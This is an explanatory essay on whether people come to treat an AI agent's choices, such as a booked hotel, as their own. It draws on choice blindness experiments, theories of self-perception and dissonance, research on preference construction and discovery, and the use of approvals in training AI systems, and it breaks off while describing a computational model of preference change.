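# Do people adopt as their own the choices an AI agent made for them?

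## What would it mean to adopt an AI agent's choice as one's own?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as booking a trip or editing a document, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Many agents pause for the user to approve what they have proposed or already done, which the user can do by clicking a button, giving a rating or not objecting. The user may later adopt the choice, which means coming to treat it as their own although the agent made it. Adoption can show in what they remember, the reasons they give, what they like or what they choose later. If approval leads to adoption, some of what people tell an agent they want may have started with the agent.

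Travel offers an easy example of the arrangement. Dent (2026) reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* that the company's agent can book trips, restaurants and concert tickets. Google announced hotel booking in AI Mode, its conversational search engine, in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*. In AI Mode, users complete the last steps themselves by choosing a room type, reviewing the cancellation policy and paying, according to Search Engine Journal.

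Suppose someone asks an agent to find a hotel for three nights under a certain price, without mentioning noise or location. The agent proposes a quiet hotel outside the centre. The user looks at the photograph and the price and approves it. A month later, a friend asks what kind of hotel they like, and the user says they like quiet ones a bit outside the centre, a preference they had never stated before.

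### Four kinds of adoption

The user may remember the choice as theirs. This is a matter of source memory, which is memory for where an idea or a decision came from, as distinct from memory of its content. It is a slippery case, because the user did do something. "I booked a quiet place" can be ordinary shorthand, in the way that people say they built a house when builders did the work. It becomes a false memory if the user recalls searching through hotels and picking this one. (Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that the option they are shown as their choice is not the one they chose, is a more drastic failure.)

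The user may also give reasons for the choice. For example, when asked why they are staying at a quiet hotel that the agent booked, they may say that traffic keeps them awake. That may be true, but it played no part in the booking if the agent picked the hotel on price.

Adoption can also mean liking the option more, so that the user now rates quiet, outlying hotels higher than they would have before the booking. Or it can mean choosing the same kind of option again without an agent, as when the user looks for a hotel outside the centre on their next trip.

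Any of these can occur without the others. One user may falsely remember picking the hotel, remember it as a mistake they can't explain, and book in the centre next time. Another may know that the agent picked it but give reasons for the choice when a travelling companion complains about the bus ride, even if their own taste hasn't changed. A third may come to like the hotel more while correctly crediting the agent, be unable to say what the appeal is, and keep booking central hotels because their meetings are there. A fourth may return to the same hotel while rating it no higher than before, remembering clearly that the agent found it, and having no reason to give for going back.

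So an experiment that shows people defending a choice they did not make is only weak evidence of what they will book next. The four forms of adoption also differ in their consequences. A false memory of having picked a hotel is mostly harmless if nothing else changes, but a change in liking or in later choices affects what the person will ask for and what any system that learns from them will learn.

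### Explanations that look like adoption

The user's answer to the friend has several other possible explanations. The most ordinary is that the agent guessed right. The user may always have preferred quiet hotels without ever being asked, and the agent may have inferred this from earlier bookings. A good agent should often produce this result. Other explanations assume that something happened after the user approved the choice, or that the approval meant less than it seemed to. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

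| Explanation | What happened in the hotel case | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| An existing taste | The agent guessed correctly | Ask about hotels before the agent proposes one |
| A good stay | The user slept well and learned from it | Ask after the approval but before the trip |
| Familiarity | This is now the sort of hotel the user knows | Show other people the same hotel as often, with nothing to approve |
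| Habit | The user repeats the last booking without weighing it | Change the city and the booking site |
| Politeness | The user praises the choice because someone seems to expect it | Let users answer anonymously |
| Not bothering to object | The hotel was acceptable and the user wanted to move on | Make refusing as easy as accepting, with other hotels in view |

A user who likes a quiet hotel the agent chose may learn to prefer quiet hotels. This is a reasonable way to acquire a preference, and the user isn't mistaken about anything. It isn't adoption, since they would have learned the same from a hotel they had found themselves. But the agent determined which experience they had, and they learned nothing that week about the hotel above the market square, which they might have liked more. As with adoption, this makes it hard to know what they would have preferred without the agent.

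People probably often don't bother to object to an agent's choice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on interviews and a follow-up survey with software practitioners about the permissions they give to AI agents. How closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and practical things like time and fatigue. Software work differs from booking a hotel, but there is no obvious reason tired people would be more attentive when the stakes are lower. A log of approvals also doesn't show whether someone compared six hotels before clicking or was just clearing a queue of prompts late at night.

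This explanation covers the click but not what the user said a month later, unless the user later treated the click as a sign of their own taste. Politeness can explain the answer to the friend, but it predicts that the preference will disappear when the user books alone.

### Two kinds of preference, and how systems learn from them

A stated preference is what a person says they want or like. A revealed preference is what their choices imply they want. If a traveller chooses the quieter of two hotels at the same price, an observer infers that they preferred it, even if they say they love city life. The two kinds of preference often differ, and neither is necessarily accurate, because people misdescribe themselves and also choose in haste or from poor options.

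The answer to the friend is a stated preference. The click on approve can be read as a revealed preference, but strictly it implies only that the user preferred this hotel to the trouble of refusing it and looking further, since those were the only options. How much more an observer can infer is partly a statistical question, and depends on what the user would have done with other proposals.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) concerns shopping agents that can go from recommending a product, through a shortlist, a cart and a checkout, to buying it. In one of the paper's safeguards, a second, cheaper model receives only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, and assesses whether they are enough to justify going ahead. If they are not, a controller stops the agent at "confirm" and the shopper has to decide. This helps prevent the agent from treating a known taste as consent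 to spend money. In the hotel case, the tempting mistake is to infer someone's taste from their consent to spend money.

That inference matters because developers train AI systems on people's judgements, which is called preference-based training. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two outputs for the same request and mark the better one. Developers use many of these judgements to train a separate reward model, which learns to predict them and can then score outputs that no person has seen. They then adjust the original system until its outputs tend to score well. Developers can also use ratings or approvals, so that accepting a hotel counts in favour of similar proposals and refusing one counts against them. This works best if the judgement reflects something the person wanted anyway. If the hotel user's taste came partly from approving the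 hotel, their answers about hotels a month later would seem to confirm what the system had learned, but they would be much weaker evidence than they appeared.

### How people want to delegate

This matters mainly because people seem to want something between making their own choices and handing them over completely, at least for many tasks.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 possible uses of an agent in nine areas of life, and each respondent judged one use from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Travel had the highest mean (2.40), just above communication (2.37), and mental health and emotional support had the lowest (1.51). But even for travel, only 21.1%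 of answers were "the entire amount". Across all areas, 15.0% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16.0% were "none". Respondents also trusted a team of a human and an AI more than an AI agent alone (3.43 versus 3.02 on a five-point scale).

People who wanted at least some automation then described in their own words how the AI should do the task. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and emphasize it, but only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers, or about 190, explicitly kept review, approval or the final say for the human, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result. Others may also have wanted an approval step, since respondents weren't asked about one and some may have taken it for granted. The wish for final authority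 is therefore a theme in the answers but can't be reported as the majority's view.

One of the survey's correlations has the hotel problem. Respondents who had already used AI for a particular task wanted more of that task automated, by 0.16 points on the scale after adjustment for trust, expected savings and much else. Using an agent may make people want to use agents more, or people who already like the idea may be the first to try it. A survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations, and these respondents were judging imagined scenarios.

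In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 participants traded coloured chips for profit in groups of three. Each person played three games, each with a different form of AI help from the same underlying model. An "advisor" proposed a move, which the player could accept or revise. A "coach" commented on a move the player had already drafted. A "delegate" made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Using the help was optional on every turn. Afterwards, 44% of participants said they would pick the advisor if they played again, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them. One person who chose the advisor wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

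Zhu and colleagues argue that preferring the advisor to the delegate costs people money, because groups gained most when they had the delegate. The evidence for this cost is thin. The gain over human-only groups loses significance once the researchers correct for testing several assistants (adjusted p = 0.10), and the human-only groups came from an earlier experiment. The evidence for the preference itself is much stronger. But people could not veto this delegate, and they might feel differently about one they could stop.

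Of the advisor users who asked for an offer, 71% sent it exactly as the model had written it. With the coach, players drafted their own offer first, and only about 30% changed it after the model commented. The first draft mostly survived in both arrangements, even though the model had written it under the advisor. These figures call for caution because players chose when to ask for help, had sixty seconds a turn, and had no reason to change a draft the coach agreed with. The game also can't show whether anyone adopted the model's offers as their own, because the experimenters determined what each player was supposed to want by assigning their chip values.

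Approval fits these wishes fairly well. Spelling out every preference in advance is tedious, and people may not know their preferences until they see an option. Checking each step uses up the time the agent was meant to save. A single yes or no near the end lets the agent do the work and the user make the final decision, which is probably part of why approval is so common. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. The fifth, which operated a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions for that browser. They also found the frequent prompts burdensome, and the usual alternative, having another AI model review the actions, gave users little insight or control.

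Having the last word gives the user only narrow control. The hotel user could have refused, so in that sense nothing happened without their consent, but the agent chose which hotel they would be consenting to. Designs that reduce the burden of prompts may narrow this control further. Zhu and colleagues suggest a "veto window", in which the agent's action goes through unless the user stops it in time. The quiet hotel would then be booked by evening if the user did nothing, and the booking would be recorded as approved even if the user had never opened the message.

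## Do people notice when they are handed a choice they did not make?

A user has to open the agent's message to have a chance of noticing that it booked a hotel they would not have picked. Experiments on choice blindness test how well people notice when they are handed an option they turned down only a few seconds earlier, which ought to be easy. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues, most of them at Lund University in Sweden, introduced the method in 2005. Researchers now disagree about how blind the participants really are.

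### The card trick

The first experiment used sleight of hand and pairs of photographs of women's faces. The experimenter showed the participant two cards for a few seconds, laid them face down and asked the participant to point to the more attractive face. Usually she then slid that card across the table. In a few rounds, though, each card had a second card hidden behind it, showing the other face. The experimenter slid over the card hidden behind the participant's choice and swept the chosen card into her lap. The participant picked up the photograph they had rejected and explained why they preferred it.

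Participants in the 2005 experiment saw 15 pairs each, and the experimenter swapped the faces on three of them. According to Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants let 87% of the swaps pass at the time and still had not detected 70% of them after the experiment ended. (The remaining 13% is a share of swaps, though later papers sometimes give it as a share of people.)

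*Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) reports that some people who were handed a face they hadn't chosen explained their choice by praising details that only that face had, such as earrings. They can't have been remembering why they chose. The researchers also found few differences between the reasons people gave for swapped faces and for faces they had really picked. That doesn't prove people invent their reasons for real choices too, since invented and remembered reasons can sound the same.

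The share of swaps counted as noticed depends on whether later reports are included. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated the card trick with 40 participants, mostly students, and three swaps each, for 120 in all. Participants reported 11% of the swaps immediately. They caught another 9% slightly later, when the experimenter gave them the other face to rate and they recognised it as the one they had picked. For a further 13%, they said only in the debriefing that something had seemed strange. Counting these last reports is generous, because someone who has just learned of a trick has a reason to say they suspected one. Even with them included, participants noticed only a third of the swaps.

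### Jam, gambles and elections

Strangers' faces are easy to mix up, so the same group also tested choices between jams and between teas. The 2011 chapter by Johansson and colleagues describes a supermarket tasting stand where customers compared two jams or smelled two teas, said which they preferred, then sampled their favourite again and explained the choice. The jars had a concealed chamber that let the experimenters serve the other variety the second time. Customers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed more than half even when the two varieties were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or mango tea and tea that smelled of Pernod.

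A study of gambles comes closer to what an agent's user does. Participants chose between pairs such as a 45% risk of losing £100 and a certain loss of £50. They then saw the gambles again, each with one option highlighted as their choice, and had to confirm or reject it. For some gambles, the experimenters had highlighted the option the person had not chosen. Very few participants noticed, and they were as satisfied with the altered choices as with their own. When they went through the gambles a third time, their choices had shifted toward the altered ones. The study was unpublished when the researchers described it, so it is weaker evidence than the others.

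In a 2012 survey on moral issues in the Swedish public debate, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reversed some of the participants' answers and then asked them about those answers. They noticed about half of the reversals.

The group also ran an experiment in the streets of Malmö and Lund during the last weeks of the 2010 Swedish election campaign. People stated how they meant to vote and then marked their views on 12 campaign issues. While pretending to take notes, the experimenter filled in a second set of answers that favoured the other coalition, then used a sticky notebook to press them over the originals. People then had to justify some of the false answers. They noticed 20% of them, and nearly always concluded that they had misread the question the first time. When the experimenter added up the answers, 91% of participants got a total that favoured the coalition they had not planned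 to vote for.

When participants were asked again how they would vote, 10% had switched coalitions and 22% had gone from a firm intention to none. The researchers' claim that more than half of the voters were open to moving also counts several other groups, including about 12% who had been undecided all along. The 10% is the more telling figure, but it measures intentions a few minutes later, and the researchers told participants about the false answers soon afterwards, as Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) point out in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*.

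### What people choose the next time

People who are handed a face they did not choose often pick it when they choose again. In the 2013 experiment, Johansson and colleagues had participants choose from all 15 pairs a second time, with no swaps. Participants repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time when they had been given the face they chose, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap. For swaps they had not detected by any of the three criteria, the figure was 43.8%, so they picked the face they had first rejected more than half the time.

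The 43.8% may partly reflect weak preferences. People probably miss swaps mainly on pairs where they had little preference, and they might have changed their choice on those pairs anyway. Without a swap, people changed their choice on 6.7% of pairs, which would be 8 out of 120. About 80 swaps went undetected. Even if all 8 changes fell among those 80 pairs, people would have repeated their original choice on roughly 90% of them, about twice the observed 43.8%.

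So the result can't be due to preferences so weak that people would have chosen differently on another day. People could still have preferred one face only slightly and picked it again partly because they remembered picking it before. In that case, the swap changed what they believed they had chosen, and they stayed consistent with that belief.

Extra looking time could also explain the change in preference, since someone who holds a face and talks about it looks at it for longer, and people tend to like things more as they become familiar. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues gave 20 new participants the swap and openly handed another 20 the face they had not preferred, to look at for ten seconds. People returned to their original choice about 62% of the time after a swap and 78.3% of the time after extra looking. The researchers conclude that exposure cannot be the mechanism,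 which is a bit strong, because the difference only just reaches statistical significance and the test treats each person's three trials as if they came from three different people. Exposure probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but it may explain some of it.

Attractiveness ratings in the first experiment also shifted after swaps. When participants rated the faces one at a time at the end, they rated the face they had originally preferred 1.2 points out of ten higher than the other on normal trials, but only 0.2 points higher after a swap. The gap narrowed mostly because they rated the rejected face higher, while their rating of the original favourite barely fell.

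Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, saw a flaw in these ratings. Directly after explaining a choice, participants had rated the face in their hand first and the other one second. Anyone who gave the first face a good mark without much thought would have produced the effect, and could have carried it over into the later ratings. (It can't account for the repeated choices in the second experiment, which had no ratings.)

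Taya and colleagues therefore ran the procedure on a computer with 32 participants in Singapore and moved all ratings to a separate task about six minutes later, with the faces in random order. Twenty-five of the participants rated the faces again online after 9 to 29 days. The table shows how much higher participants rated the face they originally chose than the other one, in standard deviations of each person's ratings.

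| What the participant did | After some minutes | After about two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only chose | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Chose, then explained the real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Chose, then explained the swapped face | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The shift still appeared with the better design, but it was smaller. On average, people still preferred the face they had first picked, though by less than before. Two weeks later, the shift had disappeared. Explaining a real choice also made people more attached to it for a while, which suggests that some of the effect comes from giving reasons rather than from the trick.

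### Attitudes a week later

Changes to political attitudes seem to last longer. Strandberg and colleagues gave students at Lund a tablet with 12 statements about health care, education and the environment. Participants marked how far they agreed with each one on a line from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the midline. Half the participants only read out their positions, and the other half also explained them. Every answer had a "change" button next to it, and the experimenter pointed it out to anyone who hesitated. Participants filled in a paper survey on the same issues a few minutes later, and another about a week later.

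The first experiment had 140 participants and the second had 232, and in both, participants corrected about half of the altered answers. When they accepted an alteration, their own answer a few minutes later fell on the altered side of the midline 73% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. After a week, the figures were 41% and 47%. Over the same week, 12% and 17% of unaltered answers crossed the midline.

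These percentages again describe only the swaps that people accepted. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which answers to alter. By this measure, the alterations shifted attitudes by 12 to 13 points out of 100 within minutes. A week later, judging by the paper's models, about 5 points remained in the first experiment and 7 in the second. The effect is modest, but the participants produced it themselves, without being given any arguments.

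The paper's other main claim is that people adopt an altered answer more strongly when they explain it. When people accepted an altered answer, their attitudes moved about ten points further if they had argued for it than if they had only read it out. However, people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the alterations (53.3% against 43.6% in the first experiment), so the ones they accepted may have been on issues they cared less about. Across all altered answers, whether corrected or accepted, the extra shift was only about three points in each experiment and was not statistically significant. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer did not move further either. Giving reasons plausibly matters, and Taya and colleagues' ratings also suggest that it does, but these results don't settle the question.

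It isn't clear why attitudes kept some of the change when ratings of faces did not. Perhaps a person who has defended an opinion can recall both the opinion and the argument a week later, whereas few people can recall having defended a stranger's face. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) have since applied the method to religious attitudes, and they propose it as a way to bring religious beliefs under experimental control.

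### How strong were the preferences?

People are more likely to correct an altered answer when they were confident in the original. In Strandberg and colleagues' two experiments, average confidence in the original answer was 70 and 77 out of 100 where people corrected the alteration, and 56 and 58 where they let it pass. People also corrected alterations to extreme answers more often than alterations to mild ones. But even those who let an alteration pass had, on average, felt more certain than uncertain about their original answer, and participants who described themselves as politically engaged corrected no more than others did.

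Results from other materials are mixed. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps in one experiment, and adults in another noticed nearly every change to their answers about misdeeds such as cheating in an exam. But when Sauerland and colleagues made the choices more relevant to the children and adolescents in their study, it made no difference to how often they noticed. In general, people probably notice swaps fairly reliably when they have a clear preference, but not when they have a mild one. This is a problem for the use of AI agents, because people are likely to delegate many of the choices they feel only mildly about.

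### Noticing and saying so

These detection rates all depend on what people report, but a person can notice a swap and not mention it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for such people by measuring participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The 64 participants did the task on a computer, 41 choosing between colour photographs and 23 between grey portraits of women. On 8 of the 30 rounds, for five seconds the computer showed the picture the participant had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice.

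Their participants spoke up far more often than those in the early experiments, as the next table shows.

| Experiment | Participants | Swaps per person | How a person could object | Swaps reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, face cards | 40 | 3 | By speaking up | 11% |
| Taya and colleagues, faces on a screen | 32 | 5 | In a typed explanation | 16.9% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, political answers | 140 and 232 | 2 | With a "change" button | 48.4% and 50.4% |
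| Grassi and colleagues, photographs | 41 | 8 | By speaking up | 56.4% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces on a screen | 23 | 8 | By speaking up | 59.8% |

The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to isolate a cause. People clearly become more likely to object as the number of swaps increases. In the photograph group, only 10 of the 41 people objected to the first swap.

Before revealing the swaps, the experimenters asked participants whether they had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 in the photograph group mentioned the wrong pictures. Once they knew about the swaps, participants picked out 83% of those they had not reported, with few false alarms. Many of those who had objected only some of the time said they had first blamed a wrong key press or a fault in the program. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part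 of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for whatever picture was on the screen.

This is good evidence that people can notice a swap without reporting it, at least for photographs of different scenes. The evidence is much weaker for faces, which the original studies used. With faces, participants could later pick out only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, and they made more false alarms. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of all unreported swaps, but 115 of the 135 cases behind that estimate come from the photograph group. People who have just been told about the swaps may also look at the pictures again and work out which must have been wrong, without having noticed at the time.

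Pupil measurements leave it unclear whether people notice swaps they don't report. Pupils widened after swaps in both groups, whether or not the person objected. In the face group, they widened even for swaps that people neither reported nor recognised afterwards. Either those people noticed and forgot, or their pupils responded to a mismatch they were never aware of. In 2013, Johansson and colleagues cited pupil data as evidence against unreported noticing, because pupils had not widened on missed swaps in a study then in preparation. But according to Grassi and colleagues, the same five researchers reported in 2023 that pupils do widen on missed swaps, and attributed this to mental effort.

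Johansson and colleagues have a better argument, based on the later choices. When participants chose again, those who had detected a swap mostly returned to their first choice (82.5% of the time), whereas those who seemed not to have detected it mostly did not. If the silent participants had known which face they first chose, one might expect them to go back to it too. Grassi and colleagues reply that many of them had changed their minds, because they had no strong view and found the other picture just as good. But Grassi and colleagues did not ask participants in their experiments to choose again, so those experiments can't show whether people who noticed and kept quiet came to prefer what they were given.

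That would be worth knowing, because these quiet participants are more like an agent's user than the fooled participants are. They noticed that the result wasn't what they had picked, found it acceptable, and explained it when asked.

### Trust in whoever hands over the result

Whether people report a swap also depends on how reliable the experimenter seems. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, gave 77 students a computer version of the face task with swaps in rounds 7, 10 and 14. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error stopped the program after round 8, and an actor playing a researcher came in and fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he wasn't up to the job. At the next swap, in round 10, 44% of those who had met the unsure researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had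 met the confident one and 13% of the group that had seen no error. By the last swap, in round 14, the groups no longer differed reliably.

The researchers found the same pattern when an actor in the waiting room praised or criticized the laboratory to 41 students before they began. In an online version with 442 people, a welcome message that made the research team look inexperienced produced a small difference. In both studies, the difference appeared only at the first swap.

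In the last two experiments, people with a poor opinion of the researchers also claimed slightly more often that the computer had shown them the wrong face when it had not. So distrust probably made people more willing to blame the experimenter for a mismatch, without improving their memory much. A trusting participant would blame their own memory or let the mismatch go. Even among the distrustful, fewer than half reported any given swap.

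*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) found that people who were warned of possible errors when identifying suspects from a line-up detected false results faster, but no more often, than people who were not warned. If people stayed silent mostly out of politeness, the warning should have led more of them to speak up.

A user whose agent usually gets things right is in a similar position to the participants who met the expert. If a hotel booking looks slightly off, the user may conclude that they forgot what they had asked for. After the agent makes an obvious mistake, the user will probably check more carefully, although participants in these experiments stayed more vigilant for only a few rounds.

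### Users who know who chose

In nearly all of these experiments, people made a choice and the experimenters then misled them about what it was, so participants believed they were defending their own decision. But the user who approved the quiet hotel never chose between it and another hotel, and usually knows that the agent picked it. The experiments show how readily people can supply reasons for a result once they take it to be theirs, but they can't show that this user will treat the hotel as their own choice.

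Knowing where a choice came from may undo much of the effect. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 participants rated how sympathetic 20 faces looked, and the experimenters then altered three of each person's ratings by three points out of ten. Participants missed nearly 41% of the alterations. But when the experimenters revealed that some ratings were false and asked for the originals, participants gave the false rating in only 3% of cases, so accepting a false rating had not erased their memory of the original.

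Some agents do create a situation like the card trick, in which the user chooses one thing and receives another. A user might pick a hotel from a shortlist, but the agent books a different one because the first has sold out, then sends a confirmation with a photograph and a price.

Users ordinarily know that the agent made the choice, so the most relevant experiment is one that included a group that was not deceived. In *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*, Olson, Artenie and colleagues asked 145 students about their tendency to avoid unpleasant experiences, then had them explain three of their answers. One group explained its real answers. A second explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered to show less avoidance, and 80% did not notice. A third explained answers altered in the same way, but knew that they were hypothetical.

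A week later, both groups that had explained altered answers reported less avoidance on those three items, and the researchers found no large difference between the groups. The change did not spread to other items on the same scale. The groups averaged fewer than 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderately larger effect among those who were deceived. Still, the results suggest that people can move towards an answer they know isn't theirs if they have had to make a case for it. A user can click "approve" without making a case for the agent's choice, though they may have to make one later, such as when a friend asks why they are staying so far from the centre.

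## Why would people infer what they want from what was done?

If an AI agent picked a user's hotel and a friend asks why they are staying so far from the centre, the user may have no reason to recall. But they know they approved the hotel. Several theories in psychology explain how people infer what they like from what they did, or even come to like something because they chose it. Some economists think people mostly discover what they liked all along. Nearly all of this work concerns choices people made themselves, so we have to work out what it implies for approving an agent's choice.

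### Watching oneself or easing discomfort

According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967, people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an observer would. Someone who notices that they order fish at every restaurant concludes that they like fish. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, traces the theory to two assumptions: people can't directly observe what produces their behaviour, and others reward them for explaining it by what they believe and want, so they make their best guess. For Bem, the guess changed how people saw their attitudes but didn't change any underlying attitude.

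An observer also takes the circumstances into account. Someone who watched the user click through forty prompts in a row would learn nothing about the user's taste in hotels from the one prompt about a hotel. If users judge themselves the same way, they should infer little when they remember barely looking at the prompt or already know what they like. In a 1970 passage that Greenwald (1975) quotes, Bem and a co-author limited the theory to cases where a person's internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable". The theory therefore predicts the largest effect for a user who has no settled view about hotels and has forgotten the circumstances of the click.

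According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, from the 1950s, people find it unpleasant to hold conflicting thoughts. Once they have acted, they can't remove the conflict by acting differently, so they change a belief or a desire. For example, someone who loves city life but has paid for a non-refundable room on the outskirts might decide that they needed a quiet week.

Researchers have tested the role of discomfort by giving people something else to blame for it. The encyclopedia article *Self perception theory* describes an experiment in which participants took a placebo pill that they expected to make them tense, relax them or do nothing. When participants had little choice about what they did next, their attitudes didn't change, which fits both theories. When they had a free choice, those who expected the pill to make them tense still didn't change their attitudes, presumably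 because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. Bem's theory doesn't obviously explain this, since an observer's guess doesn't depend on how tense anyone feels.

For most approvals, dissonance theory predicts very little, because a user who finds the hotel acceptable has no conflict to resolve. It predicts a change in taste when the user approves something they would normally avoid, feels free to refuse it and can't cancel. Even then there is an easier way out. The user can put the booking down to the agent, which removes the conflict and leaves their taste alone. (Fritz Heider's older balance theory would predict that people who like their agent come to like what it picks. Festinger's objection to such a general wish for harmony, as Cushman recounts it, was "I like chicken, chickens like chicken food, and I don't like chicken food.")

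Greenwald describes a case in which the two theories make opposite predictions. An experimenter reminds people of their original attitude. If dissonance drives the change in attitude, the reminder should increase the change by sharpening the conflict. If self-perception drives it, the reminder should reduce the change, because people who can recall what they thought don't need to infer it. An agent could run the same test by showing the user a note from last year that they wanted to be near the museums. Greenwald doubted that such experiments could decide between the theories. One difficulty is that a reminder may sharpen the conflict for some people and remove the need to infer for others.

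*Dissonance and self-perception*, a review of the dispute between the two theories, proposes that self-perception explains attitude change after behaviour that broadly fits a person's attitudes, and that dissonance explains it after behaviour that goes against them. This division suits approvals of an agent's choices fairly well. Users probably find most of what they approve acceptable, so if they adopt a choice as their own, they would usually be making a mild inference about what they want and only occasionally coming to terms with a bad booking.

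### Preferences made on the spot, or found out

Bem and Festinger both described what happens to an attitude after someone acts. Researchers who study preference construction doubt that a definite attitude always existed beforehand. They think people form many preferences while answering a question or making a choice, rather than recalling ones they already had.

The best-known evidence comes from Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's studies of gambles in the 1970s. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but ask a higher price to sell the second. If people were consulting a fixed ranking, choosing and pricing would put the bets in the same order. In *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, Hill (2008) credits Slovic with arguing more generally that preferences vary with how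 they are elicited.

In a 2008 article, *How actions create – not just reveal – preferences*, Dan Ariely and Michael Norton argued that something incidental, such as where a shop displays a product, can influence a choice without the buyer noticing. The buyer later remembers the purchase, attributes it to a lasting taste and acts on that taste the next time. An agent could easily have the same effect if, for example, it booked a quiet hotel and the user later remembered the hotel but forgot that they had never asked for quiet.

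If people construct their preferences on the spot, a user who is asked what kind of hotel they like can draw on the one they recently approved. But their answer should also depend on the question. If a friend asked whether they like being able to walk to dinner, they might praise the old town. The apparent adoption could then last only as long as the conversation.

The economist Charles Plott defended a nearly opposite view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have stable tastes but have to discover them through practice, incentives and feedback. Their early choices are inconsistent because they make mistakes, which become rarer with experience. In *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, Braga and Starmer (2005) show how a defender of the hypothesis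 can treat odd experimental results as errors in what people state, while still holding that their underlying preferences are consistent.

If Plott is right, users learn about hotels by staying in them, not by clicking "approve". Two people with the same underlying taste who try enough hotels should then end up wanting the same kind, whether they or an agent picked the first few.

People never learn some of their tastes because trying something new means giving up something else, as *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025) points out. They are less likely to find out whether they like things that are rare, expensive or unappealing beforehand, and their choices can settle into a pattern that never includes what they would most enjoy. An agent that always books quiet hotels could keep a user from discovering for years that they would prefer another kind. An agent could also book a hotel that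 the user would never have tried and that they turn out to love.

Agents also separate choosing an option from trying it, which theorists could previously treat as one. Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, analyse models in which a person learns their definite preference between two options only after choosing, and so trying, both. An agent's user can try a hotel they didn't choose, or approve one and then have to cancel the trip. If the user's stated taste shifts after a cancelled trip, discovery through trying the hotel can't be the cause.

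Ferreira and Gravel describe the evidence that people discover their preferences as mixed, although in several experiments people's choices became more consistent with practice. In the online experiment in *Preference Discovery*, participants did learn their tastes, but with more errors than the researchers' theory predicted. In consumer research, *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that work on preference construction may have gone too far, and that lasting dispositions are everywhere and matter a great deal.

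A more plausible view, between these two extremes, seems to be that people construct their preferences when a kind of choice is new to them, and that these preferences become firmer with experience. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) attributes this view to most researchers. It also fits the choice blindness experiments, in which people corrected altered answers more often when they had been confident in the originals. It implies that an agent should have more influence if it handles someone's first few choices of a kind, such as their first hotels in a country they have never visited, than if it takes over after twenty years of travel.

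### A model that learns from its own choices

Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, turn the idea that choices shape preferences into a working model. It describes each option by its attributes, such as price and noise, and represents a person's preferences as an ideal point on the same scales. The model calculates how far each option lies from the ideal:

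$$d_i = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j (o_{ij} - p_j)^2}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is option $i$'s value on attribute $j$, $p_j$ is the ideal value, and $w_j$ is the attention the person pays to that attribute. The closer an option is to the ideal, the more likely the model is to choose it:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{-\gamma d_i}}{\sum_k e^{-\gamma d_k}}$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the model choose its favourite more reliably. After each choice, the model compares these probabilities with what it actually chose. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the chosen option, so an unexpected choice produces a large error. The model then shifts its ideal in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

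$$p := p - \eta \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial p}$$

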